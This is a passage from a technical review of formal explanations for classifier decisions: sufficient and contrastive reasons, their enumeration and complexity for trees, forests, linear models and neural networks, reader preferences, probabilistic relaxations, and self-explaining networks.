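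One of the article's maze examples also illustrates the dispute over the score. The automaton rejects a 13-move path, and there are eight sufficient reasons for the rejection. Move 11 occurs in five of them and scores 0.625, the highest score. The last move is a sufficient reason by itself, because every 13-move path that ends with it fails, but it scores only 0.125.

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) apply the algorithm to neural networks that classify images. They use concepts such as "harbour" or "forest" as features, and erase them from the network's internal representation of an image. To test a set of concepts with one run of the network, they assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the original classification. The explanations are guaranteed only if this assumption is true.

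Their program searches for sufficient reasons directly and stops after 250 rounds or ten hours. With one slow method of erasing concepts, it found contrastive explanations but ran out of time before finding any sufficient reasons. Yu and colleagues avoid this slow start by searching for contrastive explanations first.

Canizales and colleagues also extend their partial lists by testing whether explanations found for one image apply to others that the network classified the same way. For one network's correctly classified images of cars, this raised the average number of sufficient reasons per image from 42.5 to 547.7. The method suits their aim of finding explanations that many images share. But it favours common explanations, so the longer lists could give misleading estimates of explanatory importance for a single image.

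Faster tools for computing hitting sets could also help. *A Simple and Effective ASP-Based Tool for Enumerating Minimal Hitting Sets* (2025) presents MinHit-ASP, which was faster than existing programs at listing all minimal hitting sets. It can also list only those of a given size or those that contain particular elements. The tool suits decision trees because all their contrastive explanations are available at the start. For boosted trees, much of the work is testing proposals and extracting new explanations, which a faster hitting-set program doesn't speed up.

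## Choosing a few reasons to show

Lists of features and importance scores don't provide a sufficient reason, so they don't guarantee anything about the decision. Other approaches show a few of the sufficient reasons. A short list of reasons avoids the computational pitfall if a program can find the right ones quickly. Whether it avoids the informational pitfall depends on how much the reader can learn from those reasons about the ones left out.

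### The shortest reasons

Finding a shortest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree, so Audemard and colleagues use a Partial MaxSAT solver. A solution to a Partial MaxSAT problem must satisfy every hard clause and as many soft clauses as possible. Here, the hard clauses are the decision's reduced clauses, which ensure that the chosen features guarantee the decision. Each feature has one soft clause, which is satisfied if the reason leaves that feature out.

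For the orchid with all four features, the clauses are:

- Hard: (x1 ∨ x2), (x1 ∨ x3), x4
- Soft: ¬x1, ¬x2, ¬x3, ¬x4

The solver has to include x4. If it also includes x1, it can leave out x2 and x3, which satisfies two soft clauses. If it leaves out x1, it needs both x2 and x3 and satisfies only one. The best solution is therefore {x1, x4}. An optimal solution can't contain an unnecessary feature, because removing that feature would satisfy one more soft clause.

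To find other shortest reasons, the program adds a clause that excludes the one it just found, here (¬x1 ∨ ¬x4), and requires the next one to have the same length. Any other reason for the orchid must contain x2, x3 and x4, which is one more feature than {x1, x4} has, so {x1, x4} is the only shortest reason.

In the 2021 experiment, the list of shortest reasons was usually short. For *adult*, the median instance had three shortest reasons and none had more than 256. The median time to list all of an instance's shortest reasons exceeded one second on only two of the 90 datasets, *adult* and *bank marketing*. However, out of 1,000 instances for each dataset, 16 from *mnist49*, five from *farm-ads* and three from *gisette* reached the limit of 10,000 shortest reasons.

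The greedy algorithm often finds a shortest reason, so the solver is mainly useful for proving that no shorter one exists and for listing the others of the same length.

Short reasons are easy to read, but they can be very unlike the others. In the tree with 127 features and more than ten trillion reasons, the two shortest reasons have seven features each and share six of them, while the average reason has about 55. A reader who saw only those two would wrongly conclude that the reasons hardly vary.

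The shortest reasons also leave out many relevant features. Three *adult* reasons with 16 features each, seven of them necessary and so shared by all three, can contain at most 34 different features, while the median number of relevant features is 263. (These medians may come from different instances.) Listing the shortest reasons therefore avoids the computational pitfall for most instances, but it may not avoid the informational one.

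### Reasons that suit the reader

A short reason can also be useless to some readers. Someone who identifies orchids from photographs can't check {x1, x4}, because x1 is fragrance. The longer reason {x2, x3, x4} involves only leaves, flower size and growth, which a photograph can show.

The researchers who named the two pitfalls address this in *On Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2022). They describe four ways to represent a reader's preferences:

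| What the reader specifies | Example for the orchid | Result | Computation for a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed features | anything except fragrance | {x2, x3, x4} | polynomial time |
| A condition the explanation must meet | it must mention fragrance and leaves | {x1, x2, x4} | polynomial time, but see below |
| An order of priority | avoid fragrance if possible | {x2, x3, x4} | polynomial time |
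| A cost for each feature | 5 for fragrance, 1 for the others | {x2, x3, x4} | NP-hard |

Given a list of allowed features, the program checks whether the instance's values for those features guarantee the decision. If they do, it runs the deletion algorithm on them. If they don't, no suitable reason exists. The list can exclude technical terms a patient wouldn't understand, or features an applicant can't change, such as being over fifty.

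Ordering features by priority is less strict than forbidding some of them. The program tries to delete the least wanted features first, but keeps any that the explanation needs. If the orchid had many leaves, its only sufficient reason would be {x1, x4}. Forbidding fragrance would then leave no explanation, while giving it the lowest priority would still produce {x1, x4}. The researchers suggest ordering features by how common the words in their descriptions are, since readers are less likely to understand rare words.

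Conditions are more of a problem. In the table, {x1, x2, x4} meets the condition and guarantees the decision, but x2 is superfluous, so the set isn't a sufficient reason. The article states that finding a reason that meets such a condition takes polynomial time. That can be true only if the explanation may include features that the condition requires but the decision doesn't. Otherwise, the method could efficiently determine whether some sufficient reason contains a given set of features, a problem that Capdevielle and Cifuentes proved NP-complete for trees.

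Giving each feature a penalty allows trade-offs between a reason's length and the features it includes. With a penalty of 5 for fragrance, {x1, x4} has a total penalty of 6 and {x2, x3, x4} has a total of 3. If the penalty for fragrance were less than 2, the shorter reason would have the lower total. Finding the reason with the lowest total penalty is NP-hard because setting every penalty to 1 turns it into the search for a shortest reason. The same encoding works if each soft clause is weighted by the penalty of the feature it leaves out. A solver can also stop early, and the deletion algorithm then removes any superfluous features from the best solution found so far.

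### How far preferences reduce the number of reasons

The experiments in the 2022 article tested only the version with costs. They used random forests, which classify by a majority vote of many trees. They also used an easier kind of explanation, an irreducible set of values that guarantees the result in more than half of the trees. For a single tree, this is the same as a sufficient reason. The solver had 60 seconds per instance to list all the lowest-cost explanations.

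The researchers based the costs on SHAP scores, each feature's overall importance in the forest, or word frequency, rather than on preferences supplied by real users. The table compares the average number of lowest-cost explanations with the average number of shortest ones.

| Dataset | Shortest | Cheapest by SHAP | Cheapest by importance | Cheapest by word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| compas | 6.0 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
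| employee | 8.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| heart | 41.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| placement | 50.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

These averages include only the instances for which the solver finished. On a dataset of start-up companies, the solver did not list all the shortest explanations for any of the 250 instances, but it listed all the lowest-cost ones for 38 to 42 instances, depending on the costs used.

The reduction is large, but it doesn't show that the remaining explanations suit anyone. Even arbitrary costs would leave few explanations if they took many different values, because ties would be rare.

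The costs also didn't represent the intended preferences exactly. The solver needs positive whole numbers, so the researchers reversed the sign of each score and added the same amount to each. They state that this preserves the ranking of explanations, but it does so only among explanations of equal length. Suppose x1 to x4 have importance scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1, and a higher total is better. The orchid's longer reason totals 5 and the shorter one 4, so the longer one should be chosen. The conversion gives costs of 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the longer reason now costs 7 and the shorter one 4, and the solver chooses the shorter one. The conversion therefore made the experiment favour short explanations as well as important features.

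### What preferences can hide

*Impact of Weight Functions on Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees* (Bounia, Goliot and Chafik, 2023) gives an example of how much the choice can depend on who makes it. A bank refuses a loan to a client who has no permanent contract, is over 50, earns less than 35,000 and has not repaid an earlier loan. The refusal has three sufficient reasons, each containing the unpaid loan and two of the other three features.

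One banker wants to avoid mentioning age, because the client can't change it, and is left with {contract, income, unpaid loan}. Another wants to mention the unpaid loan, but all three reasons remain because each includes it. A third wants to mention both age and the unpaid loan, which leaves {contract, age, unpaid loan} and {age, income, unpaid loan}. So the first and third bankers share no explanation.

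Repaying the loan is the only single change that would prevent the client's refusal. If she only found a permanent job, {age, income, unpaid loan} would still guarantee a refusal, and if she only raised her income, {contract, age, unpaid loan} would. The explanation without age seems the most helpful to her, since it lists only things she could change. But by preferring it, the banker has hidden the two reasons that would have shown her that a new job or a higher income alone wouldn't be enough.

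Leaving out protected features causes a similar problem. The 2022 article recommends avoiding them where possible, but this can hide a classifier's bias. In Darwiche and Hirth's college example, Robin's admission has five sufficient reasons, and three of them include her rich hometown. An explanation without protected features would be {exam, first application, grades} or {exam, first application, work}. Neither would show the bias that the other three reasons prove.

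Preferences are safest when the reader sets them and the explanation includes a note that other reasons exist. If the lender sets them, they can keep a reason out of the explanation, just as the deletion order kept out "foreign-born".

Bounia and colleagues also measured how much the choice of weights matters for trees learned from real data. They maximised the total weight instead of minimising cost, which favours longer reasons. They defined the distance between two sets of preferred reasons as the smallest number of features by which a reason in one set differs from a reason in the other. For the compas data, the average distances ranged from 0.16 to 0.5, even when some of the weights were random.

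Two different sufficient reasons differ on at least two features, because neither contains the other. An average of 0.5 therefore means that two sets of weights led to entirely different selections for at most a quarter of the instances. The researchers conclude that the explanations for a tree's decisions tend to be close together. Their measure can't show this, because it leaves out the reasons that the weights didn't select and treats two selections as identical if they share even one reason.

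### Reasons that apply to other cases

A program can also choose the reason that explains the most other cases. When features are independent and yes-or-no, the shortest reasons cover the most inputs, because each added condition halves the number that match. A longer reason can cover more than a shorter one when features are numerical, and *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (2025) presents methods for finding the explanation that covers the most.

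The other cases can also come from the reader. *On the Computation of Example-Based Abductive Explanations for Random Forests* (2024) looks for explanations that cover enough of the reference instances a user supplies. With the query language of Arenas and colleagues, a reader can request one explanation that applies to two instances. If a reader has the orchid with all four features and another that is fragrant and sympodial but has many leaves, only {x1, x4} explains both.

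*Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2026) explains a class instead of an individual decision. A global sufficient reason is a condition that guarantees the class for every input that meets it, and it may compare features with each other. In the paper's example, a bank approves any applicant who has stable employment and for whom "has debt" and "has a good credit history" are both true or both false.

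Suppose this is the bank's only rule, and an applicant has stable employment, no debt and a poor credit history. Her ordinary sufficient reason is {stable employment, no debt, poor credit history}, which oddly presents poor credit as a reason for approval. The global condition shows that poor credit is acceptable only if the applicant has no debt.

But the best condition for a class may not apply to the instance being explained. Of the 16 possible orchids, {x1, x4} covers four, more than any other condition that guarantees "Cattleya". An orchid with few leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth but no fragrance is also a Cattleya, but it doesn't meet {x1, x4}. A program that used global reasons to explain a single decision would have to consider only conditions that the instance meets.

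Comparisons between features also make the computation harder. For the decision diagrams that Calautti and colleagues study, checking whether a condition guarantees the class is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution (coNP-complete). Checking whether no other condition covers a strictly larger set of inputs is complete for a complexity class at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

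### Reasons that represent the rest

None of these methods limits how much the hidden reasons can differ from the ones shown. *Representative Sets in Propositional Abduction* (Schmidt, Maizia and colleagues, 2026) sets such a limit. It calls a set of explanations k-representative if every explanation differs from at least one member of the set by at most k elements, counting those that occur in one but not the other.

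In their example, a patient has a high fever. A weakened immune system (a) causes a fever when combined with a bacterial infection (b), a viral infection (c) or severe environmental stress (d), and the patient can't have both infections. There are five explanations if they may contain superfluous elements.

| Explanation | Distance from {a, b} | Distance from {a, d} |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 0 | 2 |
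| {a, c} | 2 | 2 |
| {a, d} | 2 | 0 |
| {a, b, d} | 1 | 1 |
| {a, c, d} | 3 | 1 |

The single explanation {a, d} is therefore 2-representative, but {a, b} is not, because {a, c, d} is too far from it. If explanations can't contain superfluous elements, only the first three remain, and any one of them is 2-representative. For k = 1, one would have to show all three.

The article also defines a most representative single explanation as one with the most explanations within distance k. For k = 2, this is {a, d}. Such an explanation is closer to what people mean by a typical reason than the shortest one is.

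Schmidt and colleagues study how hard it is to check whether a given set is k-representative. With an unrestricted knowledge base, the problem is complete for a class at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. For most of the simpler kinds of knowledge base, including sets of if-then rules, it is coNP-complete. If explanations can't contain superfluous elements, the check takes polynomial time for a few very restricted kinds of knowledge base, but only because there is never more than one explanation to represent.

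These results concern explanations drawn from a knowledge base, so they don't automatically apply to classifiers. However, one of the arguments also works for decision trees. It uses the NP-complete covering radius problem, which asks whether some string of zeros and ones differs from every string on a given list in more than r places.

Each sufficient reason in the comb-shaped tree contains one feature from every pair, so we can write it as a string with a 0 for each spine feature and a 1 for each side feature. If two strings differ in r places, their reasons differ on 2r features. A list of reasons is therefore 2r-representative exactly when every string is within r places of some string on the corresponding list. This makes checking whether a list is representative coNP-hard for trees. The problem is also in coNP, because one can quickly verify that a proposed counterexample is a sufficient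 reason and is too far from every listed one. All the reasons in this tree have the same length, so the problem is just as hard for the shortest reasons alone.

A representative set may also have to be large. In the comb with 21 features, each of the 1,024 reasons has ten others within distance 2, so a 2-representative set needs at least 94 reasons. For k = 10, two reasons are enough, one with all the spine features and one with all the side features. But each reason has only 11 features, so a reason within distance 10 of a displayed one can still be quite different from it.

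When there are few possible elements, a program can examine every combination. This is easy for the median *compas* instance, which has 16 relevant features and thus 65,536 combinations, but the median *adult* instance has 263 relevant features and far too many combinations to examine. Representative sets therefore address the informational pitfall directly, but finding them can run into the computational pitfall for the decisions with the most reasons. The bound from the lists of necessary and relevant features takes much less computation, but it is often too high to be useful.

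### Asking for another reason

Instead of choosing every reason in advance, a program can show one and let the reader ask for another. Arenas and colleagues show how to express this in ExplAIner's companion language, Opt-FOIL, which computes explanations instead of only checking them. Given an instance and a first reason, the query has two parts:

1. Consider every set of the instance's values that guarantees the decision and doesn't contain the whole first reason.
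2. Return one of these sets from which no feature can be dropped.

For the orchid and the first reason {x1, x4}, only {x2, x3, x4} qualifies. The result is always a sufficient reason, because if a smaller set of its values guaranteed the decision, that set couldn't contain the first reason either and would also have qualified.

For a decision tree, a program can answer any fixed query in this language with a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver. It finds a qualifying set feature by feature, then repeatedly looks for a smaller one.

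For a tree, the program can look for a second reason without a solver by testing whether each feature of the first reason is necessary. If one isn't, the deletion algorithm can find a reason without it, and if all are, there is no second reason. Finding a third or later reason takes more work, because it has to omit at least one feature of each earlier reason.

The query excludes only the first reason, so the second can be very similar. For the comb-shaped tree, the second reason might replace one side feature with its spine feature and keep the other ten features.

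To find a reason that differs more from the first, a program can try deleting the first reason's features before any others. If the first reason for the comb contains all the side features, this gives the reason with all the spine features. The two share only the last feature, which is necessary. This method takes polynomial time for a tree, but it doesn't always find the reason with the smallest overlap, because the result can depend on the order in which the program tries to delete the first reason's features.

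Reasons that differ greatly from each other are not necessarily the most useful. In Cooper and Amgoud's example with 184,757 reasons, the most different pairs are two sets of ten features that share none. Neither set includes the last feature, which is the only one the classifier uses.

A few distant reasons also don't show how common each feature is among all the reasons. In the tree with 127 features, the reason made up of the instance's path and the one made up of all the last tests differ on 69 features. The root occurs in one of these two reasons but in extremely few of the others. A program that can count the reasons can correct this impression by showing each feature's explanatory importance beside the examples.

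## Classifiers for which even one reason is hard to compute

For a decision tree, a program can quickly check whether a set of feature values guarantees the decision, and finding one sufficient reason takes only a series of such checks. For random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, no polynomial-time algorithm can make this check unless P = NP. For these classifiers, the computational pitfall can therefore arise in finding even one reason, not just in listing them all.

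### From linear models to neural networks

The table compares five kinds of classifier with yes-or-no features.

| Classifier | Check that a set guarantees the decision | Find one sufficient reason | Find a shortest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Random forest | coNP-complete | NP-hard | second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
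| Boosted trees | coNP-complete | NP-hard | second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | NP-hard | second level of the polynomial hierarchy |

A linear model adds up the weights of the features that are 1 and returns 1 if the total reaches a threshold. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example with weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1 and a threshold of 5. The instance (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) has a total of 6, which is 1 above the threshold. Changing x2 or x5 would raise the total, so both can vary freely. Changing x1, x3 or x4 would lower it by 5, 3 or 2, and each of these changes would bring it below the threshold. The only sufficient reason is therefore {x1, x3, x4}.

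A set of features guarantees a positive decision exactly when the possible losses from the other features add up to no more than the margin. To find a shortest reason, a program frees the features with the smallest possible losses first.

But a linear model can still have an enormous number of reasons. In another example from the same article, the first of 1,000 features has a weight of 1,000, the others have a weight of 1 each, and the threshold is 1,250. If every feature is 1, a sufficient reason consists of the first feature and any 250 of the other 999, so there are more than 10^242 reasons, all of the same length. Every task in the table is easy for this classifier, but it has too many reasons to list, and a reader shown one would learn little about which of the other features matter.

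Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, compare seven families of classifier on nine tasks, one of which is finding a sufficient reason. Decision trees allow efficient algorithms for all nine. The other six families, which include random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network, allow them for none unless P = NP. (One of the nine tasks is to find "minimum-cardinality explanations". These are not shortest sufficient reasons, because they set the remaining features to 0 instead of letting them vary.)

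Their proof for random forests starts from a logical formula with k clauses. For each clause, they build a small tree that votes 1 if the clause holds, and they add k − 1 trees that always vote 0. A majority of the 2k − 1 trees therefore votes 1 only if every clause holds. The instance to be explained has every feature set to 1, but one of the clauses requires at least one feature to be 0, so the forest returns 0. If the formula has no solution, the forest always returns 0, and the only sufficient reason is the empty set. If it has a solution, the empty set is not sufficient. Finding a sufficient reason therefore also determines whether the formula has a solution. Each tree is easy to analyse alone, but finding a reason for the whole forest is hard because the votes depend on the same features, and a program may have to try many combinations to see which votes can occur together.

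The same hardness applies to boosted trees, since a random forest is a boosted tree in which every tree has the same weight.

### Finding a reason anyway

These results concern the worst case. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021) found in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* that a SAT solver could usually find a sufficient reason in a fraction of a second for forests of realistic size. Their program writes a formula that has a solution exactly when the forest can return another class while the chosen features keep their values. If the solver proves that there is no solution, those features guarantee the decision. The usual deletion algorithm calls the solver once per feature.

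Finding a reason for a boosted-tree classifier's decision requires a solver that can also handle arithmetic, because each tree outputs a number instead of a vote. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes an encoding for such a solver, with a variable for each tree's output. Listing every reason can still take hours, as it did in the attribution experiments.

A faster method is to examine each tree separately. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) covers "tree-specific" explanations, which use the worst score each tree can give when certain features are fixed. If these worst scores still add up to the same decision, the fixed features guarantee it. A program can find each tree's worst score in one pass through the tree.

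The explanation may include unnecessary features, however, because the worst cases of different trees may not be able to occur together. Suppose one tree gives +2 if y = 1 and −1 if y = 0, and a second gives −1 if y = 1 and +2 if y = 0. Their total is always +1, so the decision is positive whatever y is. But the two worst scores add up to −2, so the method keeps y in the explanation. The majority-based explanations in the experiments on reader preferences make a similar compromise for random forests.

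Exact methods have mostly been limited to small neural networks. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, extend the hardness results from yes-or-no features to discrete and continuous ones, for networks with the common ReLU activation function. They distinguish three meanings of "sufficient", depending on what happens to the features outside the chosen set:

- Baseline: they take fixed replacement values, such as black for every pixel.
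- Robust: they can take any values within a certain distance of the original ones.
- Probabilistic: they take random values, and the decision has to stay the same with at least a given probability.

Finding a shortest set is NP-complete for the baseline version and complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy for the robust version. The probabilistic version is hard for NP^PP, the class of problems that would be in NP if one could instantly determine whether most inputs satisfy a condition. With n features and any ε > 0, finding a robust set at most n^(1/2−ε) times as long as the shortest is also hard for the second level.

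### Requiring only a high probability

A δ-sufficient reason is a set of features whose values keep the decision the same with probability at least δ when the other features take random values. An ordinary sufficient reason is the case δ = 1, which allows no exceptions, however rare. As before, one can ask for a set with no smaller δ-sufficient subset or for one with the fewest features.

For the orchid with all four features, suppose each free feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If only sympodial growth (x4) is fixed, the tree returns "Cattleya" with probability 5/8. Also fixing x2 or x3 raises this to 3/4, and fixing x1 instead raises it to 1. Without x4, the probability never exceeds 1/2. The table shows the irreducible sets for different thresholds.

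| Threshold δ | δ-sufficient reasons |
|---|---|
| above 0.75 | {x1, x4}, {x2, x3, x4} |
| above 0.625, up to 0.75 | {x1, x4}, {x2, x4}, {x3, x4} |
| above 0.5, up to 0.625 | {x4} |
| 0.5 | {x1}, {x4}, {x2, x3} |

At δ = 0.7, the longer reason splits into two shorter ones, so there are three reasons instead of two. At δ = 0.6, only {x4} remains, and at δ = 0.5 there are three again. Lowering the threshold never makes the shortest reason longer, but it can increase or decrease the number of reasons.

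Reasons that meet the same threshold can also differ in strength. At δ = 0.7, {x1, x4} guarantees the decision, whereas a quarter of the possible orchids that match {x2, x4} get a different decision. A reader who sees either reason needs to know its actual probability as well as the threshold.

In the linear model with 1,000 features, relaxing the guarantee almost removes both pitfalls. If the first feature is fixed at 1, the decision changes only if fewer than 250 of the other 999 are 1, which is extremely unlikely. Subercaseaux and colleagues show that {x1} is sufficient with probability at least 0.999999. It is also the only irreducible set at this threshold, because the probability is at most 1/2 if x1 is free. The slightly weaker guarantee leaves a single reason of one feature, compared with more than 10^242 reasons of 251 features each under the full guarantee.

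All these probabilities depend on how the free features vary. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a 0.95-sufficient reason for refusing a loan as one that applies to 95% of applicants with the same profile. That is true only if the random completions resemble real applicants, and they may not if features depend on each other, as income thresholds do.

### The cost of the relaxation

Weakening the requirement makes it harder to find an irreducible set for a decision tree. When δ = 1, the deletion algorithm finds one in polynomial time. Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find one for every tree, instance and δ. They leave open whether the problem is hard for any particular δ below 1. Finding a shortest set is hard for every fixed δ.

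The deletion algorithm can stop too early, as in the three-feature example at the start, because fixing another feature can lower the probability. For a Cattleya without fragrance, fixing x4 alone gives a probability of 5/8, but also fixing the lack of fragrance lowers it to 1/4.

Arenas and colleagues identify two kinds of tree that avoid the problem:

- If the tree is monotonic, like the orchid tree, deletion again finds an irreducible set.
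- If each subtree shares only a few features with the rest of the tree, a program can work upwards from the leaves and find even a shortest set in polynomial time. In the comb-shaped tree and the tree with 127 features, every feature appears only once, so the subtrees share none.

For other trees, they translate the search for a shortest set into a SAT problem. The translation must include arithmetic on the number of matching inputs, so it is considerably larger than the one for δ = 1.

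For linear models, deletion works for every δ if the features are independent, but computing the exact probability is #P-hard. Subercaseaux and colleagues therefore relax the requirement further by accepting a shortest set for any threshold between δ − ε and δ + ε.

Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Choose a threshold at random from this range.
2. Rank the features by how much each one supports the decision.
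3. Use binary search to find how many of the top features are needed, estimating each probability from random inputs.

The algorithm chooses the threshold at random because sampling can't reliably distinguish a probability just above the threshold from one just below it. A random threshold is unlikely to be that close to any of the probabilities the algorithm has to test. In the example with five features, the top feature gives a probability of 1/2, the top two give 7/8 and the top three give 1. If the threshold is drawn from the range 0.8 to 0.86, the algorithm will very probably return {x1, x3}, which has one feature fewer than the sufficient reason.

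The running time is polynomial in the number of features, 1/ε and 1/γ, where γ is the permitted probability of failure. But Subercaseaux and colleagues acknowledge that the method already takes a lot of computation with 500 features, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, for which their formula requires hundreds of millions of random inputs per probability estimate. For trees, a 2023 result on approximating these sets implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can meet even the looser requirement, unless SAT can be solved in quasi-polynomial time.

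### Explaining the classifier instead of the decision

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, find that a related problem is much easier. A global δ-sufficient reason is a set of features, without particular values. To test it, one draws an input at random, then draws another that has the same values for those features. The two must receive the same class with probability at least δ. (This differs from the global sufficient reasons in the previous section, which are conditions that guarantee one class.)

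For the orchid tree, {x1, x4} passes this test for δ = 0.9. Two orchids without sympodial growth always receive the same class, as do two fragrant sympodial orchids. A quarter of sympodial orchids without fragrance are Cattleyas, so two orchids from this group receive the same class with probability 1/16 + 9/16 = 5/8. The overall probability of agreement is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 × 5/8, or about 0.91. δ = 1 requires all four features.

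Fixing another feature can make one orchid's class less predictable, but it can't lower the average predictability over all orchids. So the global probability never falls when the set grows, which is why the deletion algorithm works. The algorithm takes polynomial time for decision trees if the features are independent. If the inputs come from a fixed dataset, it takes polynomial time even for neural networks and tree ensembles, provided the classifier runs in polynomial time. Finding an irreducible δ-sufficient reason for a single decision remains NP-hard for those classifiers, even with a fixed dataset.

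For δ = 1, there is exactly one irreducible global set. For lower thresholds, Bassan and colleagues prove that some functions have on the order of 2^n/√n of them, so there is again a choice between reasons. These sets also don't explain individual decisions. A rejected applicant learns which features the classifier generally depends on, but not which of her own values were enough to reject her. Yang (2026) says in *On the Computational Tractability of Probabilistic Global and Local Sufficient Explanation* that earlier work on these global reasons was purely theoretical, and that nobody had tested how useful they are in practice.

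### Networks trained to give a reason

Bassan and colleagues (2025) instead train a neural network to produce an explanation along with its prediction. The network's second output gives each feature a score between 0 and 1, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation.

During training, each input passes through the network twice. The first pass produces the prediction and the explanation. The second keeps the features selected for the explanation and changes the others in one of the three ways described above. The network is trained for three goals at once: a correct prediction, the same prediction on the second pass, and a small explanation. After training, producing an explanation takes only one pass.

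The researchers compared these networks with three methods that search for an explanation after ordinary training. The image experiments below used the robust version, in which an attack program tried to alter the prediction by changing each unselected pixel value by at most 0.12. Size is the average share of the input selected, and faithfulness is the percentage of test images on which the attack failed.

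| Method | MNIST: size / faithfulness | CIFAR-10: size / faithfulness | ImageNet: size / faithfulness | Seconds per ImageNet explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98% / 97.51% | 20.88% / 86.47% | 20.29% / 88.94% | 118.6 |
| SIS | 2.35% / 98.08% | 0.87% / 84.64% | 0.15% / 77.32% | 262.4 |
| Gradient search | 40.36% / 97.56% | 60.7% / 92.41% | 78.97% / 90.92% | 266.5 |
| Self-explaining network | 1.42% / 99.28% | 12.99% / 90.43% | 0.46% / 80.88% | about 0.0001 |

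The gain in speed is very large, but the other results are mixed. On ImageNet, the self-explaining network's sets were far smaller than those of Anchors and gradient search but failed the test for almost one image in five. Accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points on MNIST and fell by 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet. Training also takes at least twice as much computation.

The language results show a similar trade-off. For film reviews with the unselected words masked, the self-explaining network selected 29% of the text and was faithful for 98.05% of reviews. SIS selected 22.6% and was faithful for 97.89%, but took about 15 seconds per review instead of a thousandth of a second. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the network was much more faithful than SIS (95.88% against 49.29%) but selected three times as much text.

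These figures also compare different classifiers, because the other methods explained networks with ordinary training. The special training makes a network less sensitive to changes in unselected pixels, so some of the explanations' faithfulness may come from the network's general robustness rather than from a better choice of pixels.

### What "sufficient" means for these networks

None of these explanations is guaranteed to be a sufficient reason. If an attack fails to change the prediction, that doesn't prove that no change to the unselected features could. Some of the selected features may also be unnecessary, because training encourages small sets but doesn't ensure that every feature in them is needed.

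The size of an explanation also depends on what "sufficient" means. On MNIST, the robust explanations contained about 11 of the 784 pixels, but the other pixels could change only slightly, so most of the digit remained visible. When the researchers replaced the unselected pixels with black, the explanations grew to about 186 pixels. When they used random values, the explanations shrank to about five pixels, and the prediction stayed the same for 99.11% of the images.

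Five pixels surrounded by noise are unlikely to show a person why an image is a 3. The selection may instead act as a code, since training rewards any small set from which the network can recover its first prediction, whether or not a person would call that set a reason. The experiments measured size, speed and faithfulness, but not whether the explanations helped anyone understand the network.

### One reason or the only reason

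Training a network to output one explanation determines which reason the reader sees, but it doesn't remove the informational pitfall. The training objective rewards the network for having one small sufficient set and doesn't penalise it for having others. Bassan and colleagues do not report how many other sets would have passed the same test.

Suppose a network learned the loan rule with the reasons {age, purpose}, {credit} and {balance}. The preference for small sets would favour {credit} or {balance} over {age, purpose}, but the objective would not favour either of the two. The choice between them could depend on the random numbers used to start training.

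A lender could also deliberately influence the choice by adding a penalty for selecting "foreign-born", which would teach the network to leave it out whenever another small set worked. This would have the same effect as deleting that feature first, but it would be harder to detect because the preference would be in the network's weights instead of a visible deletion order.

The single-change test for necessary features can often reveal, with little computation, that the explanation shown is not the only one. If a yes-or-no feature in the explanation fails the test, some other sufficient reason omits that feature.
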